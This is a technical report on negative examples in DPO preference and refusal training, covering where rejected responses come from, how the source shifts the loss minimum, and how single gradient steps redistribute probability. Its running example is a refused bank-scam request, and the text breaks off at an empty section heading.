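# Negative examples in preference and refusal training: the model's own outputs versus outputs from other sources

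## What a negative example is and where it can come from

Preference training usually comes after a language model has learned to follow instructions. Developers take two responses to the same prompt and adjust the model so that one becomes more likely relative to the other. The response that becomes relatively less likely is the negative example, or negative. Refusal training applies this method to harmful requests, with a refusal as the preferred response and a response that complies as the negative. Developers can sample negatives from the model they are training or take them from another model, a person, a template or an existing dataset. Researchers disagree about how much the source matters, partly because the negatives they compare often differ in several ways at once.

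### A request, a refusal and a harmful answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Viewed this way, the model is a policy, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of response y given prompt x. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) formally defines a policy as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses.

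Suppose a user asks for a text message impersonating a bank to get the reader to type in a password. The policy spreads its probability over many responses. Some decline, perhaps offering to explain how such scams work, while others provide the complete scam message.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the likelihood of target responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives its loss as the average of −log π(y | x) over the targets. If every target is a refusal, the loss has no term for the scam message. Suppose a policy refuses this request 60 times in 100, writes the scam message 30 times and asks a question back 10 times, and treat each of these as a single response. If SFT raises the refusals to 80, the loss is the same whether all or none of the other 20 responses are scam messages. Scam messages will usually become rarer,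 because probabilities sum to one, but the training data doesn't mark them as responses to avoid.

A preference pair supplies that mark by joining the prompt to a chosen response (the refusal) and a rejected response (the scam message). Human raters, another language model or a reward model, which scores responses, can be used to label the two. For a plainly harmful request, a fixed rule that always chooses the refusal may be enough. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of refusal training, in which the model itself may generate both responses or the pair may come from a static dataset.

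### The DPO loss

Older methods fit a reward model to the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the pairs directly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it. The loss is

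$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, 𝒟 the dataset of pairs, and θ the parameters that training changes. The reference model π_ref stays frozen and is usually the starting model, the one that fine-tuning begins from.

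The term r̂(y) is a response's implicit reward, which is β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. The reward is positive when training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model. The margin is the refusal's reward minus the scam message's. The logistic function σ converts the margin into the probability that a rater would prefer the refusal under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. The negative logarithm of that probability is a penalty that approaches zero as the margin grows.

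The setting β determines how much the gap in log-probability must widen to reach a given margin. For a margin of 4, the gap must widen by 40 when β is 0.1 but only by 8 when β is 0.5. Smaller values therefore let the policy move further from the reference model.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

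Each update pushes the probability of the refusal up and that of the scam message down, and the weight in front sets the strength of both pushes. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2, and about 0.02 at a margin of 4, so a well-separated pair hardly affects training. A pair in the wrong order has a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate when the method is used without this weight.

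The loss does not account for how probable the negative was to begin with. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether the model often writes the pair's scam message or would never write it. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a paper on language models as counsellors, gives a case where this mattered. With scripted negatives alone, DPO learned to order the training pairs (accuracy approached 0.8), but the model's outputs did not change, because training had widened the margin by lowering the probability of responses that the model already avoided. Its behaviour changed only after the researchers added its own failed responses. A single counselling task is weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation follows directly from the form of the loss.

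The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can improve even as the refusal becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement.

### Where developers get negatives

Developers sample on-policy negatives from the current policy during training. They sample frozen-model negatives once, from a fixed copy of the starting model. Off-policy negatives come from any other source: another model, a person, a template or an existing dataset.

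The literature uses "on-policy" more loosely. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, call learning on-policy only if the current policy generates both responses, and they point out that samples from the starting model no longer qualify after the first update. *Rolling With Resistance*, by contrast, uses "on-policy negatives" for failed responses from the model before preference training, which are frozen-model negatives.

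| Source | Cost | Freshness | Likelihood under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Sampling and judging throughout training | Always current | High |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | One round of sampling and judging | Exact at the first step, older with each update | High at first, then falling |
| Earlier checkpoint of the same run | One round per refresh | As old as the last refresh | Usually high |
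| Weaker model | Low; developers may assume that its response is the worse one | Does not follow the policy | Often low; its errors may be ones the policy has outgrown |
| Stronger model | Higher per sample, and it may refuse, which leaves no negative | Does not follow the policy | Varies; fluent, but in another model's style |
| Person | Highest per response | Does not follow the policy | Usually low |
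| Template | Almost none | Does not follow the policy | Usually low, with the same few phrasings throughout |
| Minimal edit of another response | Low by program, high by hand | As fresh as the response behind it | High up to the edit, low at the changed words |

The likelihoods in the table are tendencies, which Guo and colleagues checked in one case. They used GPT-2 Large as the policy and took text continuations from an existing preference dataset built on that model. They then had a different model, PaLM 2 S, write continuations for the same prompts. GPT-2 Large assigned the PaLM 2 S continuations clearly lower log-probability than either the preferred or the less preferred continuations from the dataset. These log-probabilities are totals over whole responses, so a difference in length could account for part of the gap.

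On-policy sampling has a drawback specific to refusal training. A policy that writes the scam message once in 100 attempts yields, on average, one negative per 100 samples, and finding negatives takes longer as training succeeds. Judging the samples adds expense. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, or some 256,000 samples. They consider human feedback at that pace prohibitively expensive, so they use a language model as the judge.

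In practice, developers often use negative examples that take less work to obtain. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model and has people label them, but Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that produced such a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fit the reference model to the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. Lambert describes two recent practices. Tülu 3 combined completions from the model in training with completions from a larger pool of models, while Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

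### How a frozen-model negative goes stale

Guo and colleagues split the mismatch between data and policy into two shifts. The initial shift is the distance between the source of the data and the starting model. The gradual shift is the distance the policy then moves during training. Negatives written by another model have both shifts, while negatives sampled from the frozen starting model have only the gradual one.

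In the running example, suppose the starting model complies with the bank request by opening with "Sure, here is a message you could send". A developer samples a few thousand such answers and trains against them as negatives. After a few hundred updates, that opening is rare. The policy may now comply in another way, such as by warning that fraud is illegal and then writing the message "for a security training course". The stored negatives include no answers of this kind. Their weights are shrinking, and the remaining training signal only pushes down an answer that the policy already rarely gives.

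*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) traces the problem to training a policy on the reference model's text when the policy generates from its own distribution, which has changed by then. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that a curated set of candidates can miss failures that arise only when the model continues from text it has generated. How quickly negatives become outdated depends on how far the policy moves, and so on β, the learning rate and the length of the run.

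Freshness is therefore a matter of degree. In iterative DPO, developers train on the whole dataset, sample new responses from the resulting model and repeat, so the negatives in each round come from that round's frozen model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the interval adjustable by giving the generating model the policy's latest parameters every s updates. Training is fully online at s = 1, and larger values are more convenient but make the responses less fresh.

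Papers use the word "base" for different models, so the word alone doesn't identify which frozen model a paper sampled from. Rafailov and colleagues call the initial SFT model the "base reference policy", Razin and colleagues use "base models" for models that have had no SFT, and *Rolling With Resistance* uses "the base" for the model before preference training. On the bank request, a model with no instruction tuning may ramble or continue the prompt, while an instruction-tuned one may already refuse most of the time, so the two would supply quite different negatives.

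### Authorship, badness and resemblance

DPO does not use information about who wrote a response. If a person wrote, word for word, a scam message that the policy would have sampled, the update on that pair would be the same. The source therefore matters only because it determines which texts appear as negatives and how often. Two properties of these texts are easy to mistake for their source.

Negatives differ in how bad they are. A convincing scam message does more harm than a clumsy one, and the model being trained or another source could write either. In general preference data, the rejected response need not be bad. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to write book reviews in a particular user's manner and uses other people's real reviews as negatives. These reviews are good, but the target user didn't write them. Compared with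 negatives from a language model, they raised DPO's score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text, from 0.332 to 0.360, but lowered the score of DICE, another method in the comparison, from 0.339 to 0.302.

The other is how much the negative resembles the chosen response. "I can't help you write this message" and "I can help you write this message" share nearly every word, but the first is a refusal and the second begins a harmful answer. A scam message with no preamble has almost nothing in common with the refusal. Razin and colleagues measure resemblance with a score computed from the model's internal representations of the two responses, so the same pair can be more similar for one model than for another.

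In experiments, these properties tend to change together. Replacing the policy's own failures with a small model's output changes the author, and it probably also makes the negatives worse and less like the refusals. The properties are also hard to separate in *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual fine-tuning that trained EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs from another model, aya-3B, instead of its own. The gains were at most 1.7 points, and results were often flat or slightly negative, well short of those with self-generated pairs. *CroCo* attributes this to the pairs' provenance rather than their quality, and there is some evidence for that, since aya-3B did well when trained on its own pairs. But the swap replaced the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives.

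### Contrasting prompts

Developers of refusal training also use another kind of contrast that is easy to confuse with a negative. Besides the bank request, they may include a harmless request that looks similar, such as one for a text message warning a grandmother about fake bank messages, with a helpful answer as the target. This guards against over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. But the harmless request is a second prompt, not a response to avoid, so it yields a negative only if the developer adds a rejected response, which here would be a refusal. "I can't help with that" would then be the negative for the harmless request, even though it is the chosen response for the bank request.

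### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Under given assumptions, mathematical analysis can show what a loss rewards and in which direction a single update moves the model. For instance, Pan and colleagues assume for simplicity that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently when they work out which policy minimises the DPO loss. Such results can explain how an effect arises, but not how large it is in a real training run.

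Experiments that replace both responses in a pair can measure whether a model benefits from training on its own outputs, but not whether the benefit comes from the chosen response or the rejected one. The result can also depend on the starting model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that a first round of training on self-generated pairs helped Llama 3 more than training on existing pairs did, but helped Zephyr less. Changing only the rejected response isolates the effect of the negative example, although negatives from different sources may still differ in how bad they are and how closely they resemble the chosen response. In mathematics, a checker can confirm that a final answer is wrong, so the comparison doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Refusal experiments measure how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful prompts and how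 often it refuses harmless ones, which are the outcomes most relevant to this report.

Published training recipes are evidence of what developers found workable at full scale. But a recipe usually changes the data, the loss and the starting model together, so a good final model is weak evidence for any one of those choices, including the source of negative examples.

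## Theory of the optimum: what the source of negatives tells the model to learn

The minimum of a training loss is the policy that further training could not improve. For DPO, changing the source of negatives can move that minimum even when the chosen responses stay the same. The reasoning comes from an older statistical method that fits a model by contrasting real data with artificial noise.

### Learning a distribution by contrast

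Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, train a classifier to separate real data from noise. The classifier consists of the model's own density p_m and the density of the noise p_n. With equal numbers of data and noise samples, it estimates the probability that a sample x is real data as

$$P(\text{data}\mid x)=\frac{p_m(x)}{p_m(x)+p_n(x)}$$

If a sentence appears three times as often in the data as in the noise, the best estimate of the probability that it came from the data is 3/4. The formula gives 3/4 only if p_m(x) is three times p_n(x), which makes p_m(x) equal to the sentence's true frequency in the data. The same holds for every other sentence, so the best classifier contains an exact model of the data. The method also works for models whose probabilities do not sum to one, because training can estimate the missing scaling constant along with the other parameters.

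Any noise that covers the data leads to this minimum, but the choice of noise affects how much each sample contributes during training. In the gradient, a data sample has weight 1 − P(data | x) and a noise sample has weight P(data | x). If the model assigns a noise sample a thousandth of the probability that the noise source assigns it, the sample's weight is about 0.001. If the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 0.5. With random strings of letters as noise, a classifier could succeed by recognising English spelling, and the model would learn little about which sentences people write. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) notes that models trained against overly simple noise often underfit badly. It quotes a remedy from Gutmann and Hyvärinen, which is to fit a preliminary model to the data and use that as the noise.

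That remedy is a rule of thumb. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) shows empirically that the best noise distribution is not the data distribution, and that the best share of noise is not one half. A poor source also matters less when noise samples are easy to generate. According to Gutmann, in *NCE and its Generalizations*, noise-contrastive estimation with any valid noise approaches the efficiency of maximum likelihood as the number of noise samples per data sample grows.

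### The model as its own noise

Goodfellow takes the remedy to its limit by copying the model after every training step and using the copy as the noise for the next one. He calls this self-contrastive estimation. The model and its copy agree on every sample, so the classifier always gives 1/2, and the average gradient is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_m(x)\big]\;-\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_m}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_m(x)\big]$$

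The second term is zero. Averaging ∇ log p_m(x) over the model's own samples gives the sum of ∇p_m(x) over all x, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Gradients from individual noise samples therefore cancel on average. The remaining term is half the gradient of maximum likelihood, which for a language model is the SFT gradient on the data. The objective stays at −2 log 2 throughout because the classifier never beats chance, so the loss curve stays flat even while the model improves.

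This cancellation happens only if no samples are filtered out. In refusal training, developers usually keep only the policy's samples that comply with the harmful request. The average of ∇ log π(y | x) over those samples equals the gradient of log π(compliance | x), where π(compliance | x) is the total probability of complying, so training against them lowers that probability. The useful information comes from the person or system that sorted the samples, because sampling from the policy alone does not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

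### The minimum of the DPO loss

DPO also trains a classifier, one that predicts which of two responses is the chosen one. Suppose a developer draws chosen responses from a distribution π_w and rejected responses, independently, from a distribution π_l. For any two responses a and b, the dataset contains a chosen over b with frequency π_w(a)π_l(b), and b chosen over a with frequency π_w(b)π_l(a). The loss on these pairs is lowest when the predicted probability σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) matches the actual share in which a is chosen, which means

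$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\log\frac{\pi_w(a\mid x)}{\pi_l(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b\mid x)}{\pi_l(b\mid x)}$$

Setting r̂(y) to log(π_w(y)/π_l(y)) plus a constant satisfies this equation for every pair at once. Since r̂(y) is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

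Pan and colleagues prove this result by setting the functional derivative of the loss to zero. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected, and lowers the probability of the rest. A response that is common among the chosen can therefore still become less likely if it is even more common among the rejected.

If the negatives come from a frozen copy of the reference model, π_l equals π_ref. At β = 1 the two cancel, so the optimum is π_w. SFT on the chosen responses has the same optimum, so the negatives do not change the target in this setting. The connection with noise-contrastive estimation is also exact here, since DPO's implicit reward becomes log π − log π_ref, the log-odds that noise-contrastive estimation computes when the reference model supplies the noise. Self-play fine-tuning, which pairs existing target responses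 with the model's own outputs from the previous round, builds on this arrangement.

The formula applies when the source decides the label, for example when every chosen response comes from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. If a rater compares the responses instead, and follows the Bradley–Terry model with an underlying reward r*, then a is chosen over b exp(r*(a) − r*(b)) times as often as b is chosen over a. How often the sources produce a and b affects both outcomes equally, so it cancels out of this ratio. The policy that minimizes the loss is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r*(y)/β), the result Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO. Under this model of the rater, the source can affect that policy only by leaving some responses out of the comparisons.

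### A worked example

We treat every response to the bank request as one of three behaviours: a polite refusal that offers safe help, a curt refusal, or compliance. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Their proportions among the chosen responses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the 0.1 for compliance comes from labelling mistakes.

With frozen-model negatives, the ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities are 3, 1.5 and 1/6. At β = 1, multiplying these ratios by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the chosen distribution.

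Suppose instead that the negatives come from another model that usually gives a curt refusal, such as "No", and that their proportions are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The ratios become 6, 0.375 and 1. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 1.2, 0.075 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum gives 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32. Training against these negatives nearly eliminates curt refusals, which made up 30% of the chosen responses, but reduces compliance only from 0.6 to 0.32. Because most of the negatives are curt refusals, the training corrects style more than compliance.

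| β | Minimum with frozen-model negatives (polite, curt, compliance) | Minimum with off-policy negatives (polite, curt, compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.04, 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.92, 0.004, 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, below 10⁻¹² | above 0.999999, below 10⁻¹², 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Pan and colleagues put common settings of β between 0.03 and 0.1. At β = 0.1 the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, so the behaviour with the highest ratio gets nearly all the probability. That behaviour is the polite refusal with either source of negatives. These two minima alone therefore give a developer no reason to prefer one set of negatives over the other.

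The agreement is not guaranteed. Suppose the negatives come from an overcautious model and contain the behaviours in proportions 0.3, 0.68 and 0.02. Compliance makes up 10% of the chosen responses but only 2% of these negatives, so its ratio is 5, against 2 for the polite refusal. At the minimum of the loss, the probability of compliance rises from 0.6 to 0.86 with β = 1, and to more than 0.9999 with β = 0.1. When the negatives rarely contain the behaviour that training is supposed to remove, mislabelled examples of it among the chosen responses can make it more likely, and a small β can make it almost certain.

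This case also limits Pan and colleagues' argument that the quality of rejected responses may matter little. They reason that two rejected distributions can differ greatly where chosen responses are rare and still produce similar ratios. This holds if both distributions put enough probability on that region. In the example, compliance is rare among the chosen responses, yet its ratio is 1/6 with one source and 5 with another.

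### Fixed chosen responses with fresh negatives

Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates each rejected response. They conclude that this is approximately SFT with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Their argument starts from the DPO gradient, in which a pair with margin m has the weight σ(−m). When the margin is small, the weight is close to 1/2 − m/4. The constant 1/2 multiplies the push on the chosen response, which gives the SFT gradient. It also multiplies the push on the negative, which averages to zero for the reason Goodfellow gave. The part of the weight that depends on the negative's own implicit reward does not vanish, and it gives the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the policy generates,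 and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Altogether,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well the model can perform, and the two methods scored nearly the same in their own training runs.

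The derivation assumes independent draws and a small β, though the approximation actually requires a small margin. At a margin of 1, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. At a margin of 2 the approximation gives zero, and at larger margins it is negative. The approximation also leaves out a term as large as the KL penalty; Pan and colleagues include that term in a correction of order β. Near the minimum, the term acts in the same direction as the penalty and roughly doubles it. The derivation therefore establishes the reduction to SFT as the leading effect, but not the exact strength of the penalty.

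The earlier formula for the minimum gives the resting point without that approximation. Setting π_l equal to the policy itself and solving gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_w(y\mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the chosen distribution and the reference model. At β = 0.1, most of the weight is on the chosen distribution, and the worked example converges to 0.57, 0.30 and 0.12. With frozen-model negatives and the same β and chosen responses, the loss has a minimum where compliance practically disappears.

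This happens because fresh negatives change with the policy. As polite refusals become more common, they also appear more often among the negatives, and the push against them grows until it balances the push in their favour. The frozen copy still complies 60% of the time, so training against its outputs keeps pushing the policy towards polite refusals even after the policy has passed the proportions in the chosen data. This overshoot can be good or bad, depending on the data. Here it removes the labelling mistakes but also the curt refusals, which the raters had accepted in 30% of cases.

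Fresh negatives may still be useful in refusal training. Pan and colleagues' setup uses whatever the policy generates as the negative, including good refusals. If a developer keeps only compliant responses as negatives, the cancellation that the reduction to SFT depends on no longer holds.

### Behaviour that the data never shows

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through comparisons between responses in the dataset. If the example had a fourth behaviour, writing the scam message "for a security training course", and neither the chosen nor the rejected data contained it, its ratio would be zero divided by zero, and minimizing the loss would not constrain its probability. A policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for the four behaviours has the same loss as one with 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.90, because the first three probabilities are in the same proportions in both.

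Pan and colleagues prove a related result, that a single gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response outside the data. They use it to argue that DPO cannot promote a good response that is missing from the data. The proof assumes that training can adjust the implicit reward of each response separately. In a real network, all responses share parameters, so an update on one response also changes the probabilities of responses outside the data, sometimes in an unwanted direction.

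This gives the model's own outputs an advantage that doesn't depend on how bad they are. Negatives sampled from the starting model tend to include whatever it does often, while a template or another model may never produce some of those behaviours. But a fixed sample can miss the starting model's rare behaviours. If the "training course" answer has a probability of 0.001, there is about a 37% chance that a thousand samples won't include it.

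### The ideal source of negatives

The formula for the minimum can also run backwards: fix the policy that training should reach and solve for the negatives that would lead there. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, do this for chosen responses drawn from the reference model. That is a reasonable approximation when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses. With π* as the target policy, the ideal distribution of negatives is

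$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Won and colleagues derive an expression for the rejected distribution π_l from what they call differential information, the information that turns the reference policy into the target policy. They represent it by the ratio π*/π_ref, scaled to sum to one. They require the step from the rejected distribution to the reference to match the step from the reference to the target, up to the exponent β. Substituting π_ref for π_w in Pan and colleagues' formula and solving for π_l gives the same expression.

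The ideal negatives resemble the reference model's outputs but contain more of whatever the target policy should do less. Suppose the target probabilities for three kinds of response are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the third is compliance, and the reference model's are still 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. At β = 1, about 95% of the negatives should comply. At β = 0.1, 66% should, barely more than the reference model's 60%, because the tenth power magnifies small differences. Won and colleagues present the formula as resolving a disagreement between researchers who want the widest possible quality gap between the two responses and others who want a minimal one. On their account, neither side is right in general because the ideal gap depends on the target and on β.

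If we drop the assumption about the chosen responses, π_w replaces the first π_ref in the formula. When the chosen distribution is the target, the ideal negatives at β = 1 come from the reference model, which is the cancellation described earlier. At β = 0.1, the ideal negatives should be close to the chosen distribution, with compliance at about 13% rather than 10%. Negatives from the frozen model are worse than this ideal, so they drive the policy past the target.

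The formula is hard to use in practice because it contains π*, the target policy, and a developer who could already compute or sample from that policy would have little need for preference training. Won and colleagues confirm their theory in a small simulation, where they set the reference, target and rejected distributions by hand and DPO recovers the target. Their tests with the language model Mistral 7B compare different forms of the implicit reward on existing datasets and do not show whether the ideal negatives work.

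### Coverage and online samples

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a more general account of what goes wrong when data leaves behaviours out. They study coverage, which compares the probability that a policy gives a response with the probability that the source of the data gives it. Global coverage means that a single constant C bounds this ratio for every possible policy and response:

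$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

Here the reference model generates the data. Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO are guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only if this condition holds. The condition is extremely demanding for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, and the least likely has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷. The condition includes a policy that always writes that response, so C must be at least 10⁴⁷.

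Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which bounds the ratio for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. The online method that Song and colleagues analyse maximises the reward from a model fitted to the same offline pairs, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. The method must sample from the current policy to compute this penalty, which keeps the policy in the region that the data covers. DPO has no such check, and they prove that under partial coverage its policy can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

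The fourth behaviour shows the difference. Suppose the reference model gives the "training course" answer a probability of 0.001. A policy that gives it 0.90 has a KL divergence from the reference of about 6, compared with about 0.6 for a policy at the chosen proportions. The two policies have the same DPO loss if the data omits that answer. An online method would sample that answer nine times out of ten and apply the KL penalty each time.

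The theorem supports sampling from the current policy, but it does not show that those samples need to be negatives. The online method scores each sample without pairing it with another response, and Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new preference labels during training to future work. Their algorithm, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset and uses unlabelled samples from the current policy only to control KL divergence. They report that it outperforms DPO on summarisation and general chat benchmarks. Some of the benefit of online data may therefore come from keeping the policy near the reference model, which does not require identifying bad responses.

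### Unlimited data, exact minimisation and independent draws

The formulas for the minimum assume enough data to measure how often each response is chosen and rejected. Real responses are long and almost never repeat, so a given text usually appears only once, as either chosen or rejected. Its ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is then infinite or zero, and the loss can keep falling as the margin grows without limit. The formulas become useful for broad behaviours, such as polite refusal, if the network treats similar texts alike. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Won and colleagues derive the extent to which it does.

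Clean refusal data causes the same problem even for broad behaviours. If every chosen response refuses and every rejected one complies, the ratio for compliance is zero for any source and any β. The loss then approaches its lowest value as the probability of complying goes to zero, and it does not determine how the policy should divide the remaining probability between polite and curt refusals. Any difference between sources at the minimum must come from label noise, refusals among the negatives, or kinds of compliance that one source contains and another lacks.

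Exact minimisation is also a strong assumption. To reach the minimum with frozen-model negatives at β = 0.1, the odds of a polite refusal against compliance must rise by a factor of 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. Pan and colleagues' DPO runs make two passes through the data at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If a run stops before the minimum, the final policy depends on the path training took, and two sources of negatives with almost the same minimum can produce different paths.

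The two responses in a pair are not independent if, for example, the developer makes the negative by editing a few words of the chosen response, or pairs the best and worst of several samples for the same prompt. The minimum then depends on which responses the developer paired together, as well as on π_w and π_l.

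## Theory of the gradient: where probability goes when a response is pushed down

When a DPO run stops before the minimum of its loss, the individual updates determine where the policy ends up. An update that lowers the probability of a negative response must raise that of others. Which responses gain depends heavily on how likely the negative response was before the update.

### Two ways to lower the probability of a token

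The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each one by a normalising term, the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every token shares this normalising term, so changing one logit changes every probability.

The most direct way to push a token down is to minimise log p, which is SFT in reverse. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced another penalty to stop language models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

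$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\log(1-p)$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), while the derivative of log p is 1/p. Dividing the first by the second relates the two gradients:

$$\nabla_z\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_z\log p,\qquad \nabla_z\log p=\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}$$

Here **p** is the vector of all the probabilities, and **e** has a 1 at the unwanted token and zeros elsewhere. The two losses push in the same direction with different strengths. The factor p/(1 − p) is about 2.3 for a token with probability 0.70, 0.05 for one with probability 0.05, and 0.001 for one with probability 0.001. The unlikelihood loss therefore has almost no effect on a token that the model is very unlikely to produce.

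Lowering log p, by contrast, reduces an unwanted token's logit more when the token is less likely. For a step of size 1, the reduction is 1 − p, which is 0.30 for the token at 0.70 and 0.95 for the token at 0.05.

Sampling negatives from the policy also limits how strongly training pushes down rare tokens. If a developer lowers log p only when the policy produces the unwanted token, a token with probability 0.05 is pushed down in one sample out of 20. The average push is p times the gradient of log p, which equals the unlikelihood gradient multiplied by 1 − p. If the negatives come from a template or another model, the same rare token can appear in every pair, and it is pushed down at full strength each time.

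### One step on three tokens

Suppose a policy usually complies with the bank request from the earlier sections. It opens with "Sure" 70% of the time, with "I" (the start of a refusal) 25% of the time, and with "Absolutely" 5% of the time. A developer uses template answers that begin with "Absolutely" as negative examples and takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower that token's log-probability. The logit of "Absolutely" falls by 0.95, while the logits of "Sure" and "I" each rise by the token's own probability, 0.70 and 0.25. Applying the softmax again gives the second row of the table.

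| Update | "Sure" | "I" | "Absolutely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Lower log p of "Absolutely" | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Lower log p of "Sure" | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Unlikelihood loss on "Absolutely" | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Unlikelihood loss on "Sure" | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Pushing down "Absolutely" makes refusals rarer. "Absolutely" loses about 0.04, "I", which starts the refusal, loses 0.07, and "Sure" gains all the probability they lose. Pushing down "Sure" instead raises both other tokens, with most of the probability going to the refusal. With the unlikelihood loss, pushing down "Absolutely" changes almost nothing.

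A short calculation shows which tokens gain. For a small step on log p, a token i other than the negative becomes more likely only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_{\text{neg}}$$

The sum of squares in the example is 0.555. When "Absolutely" is the negative, the threshold is 0.505, and only "Sure" has a probability above it. When "Sure" is the negative, the threshold is below zero, so every other token gains probability.

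### The squeezing effect

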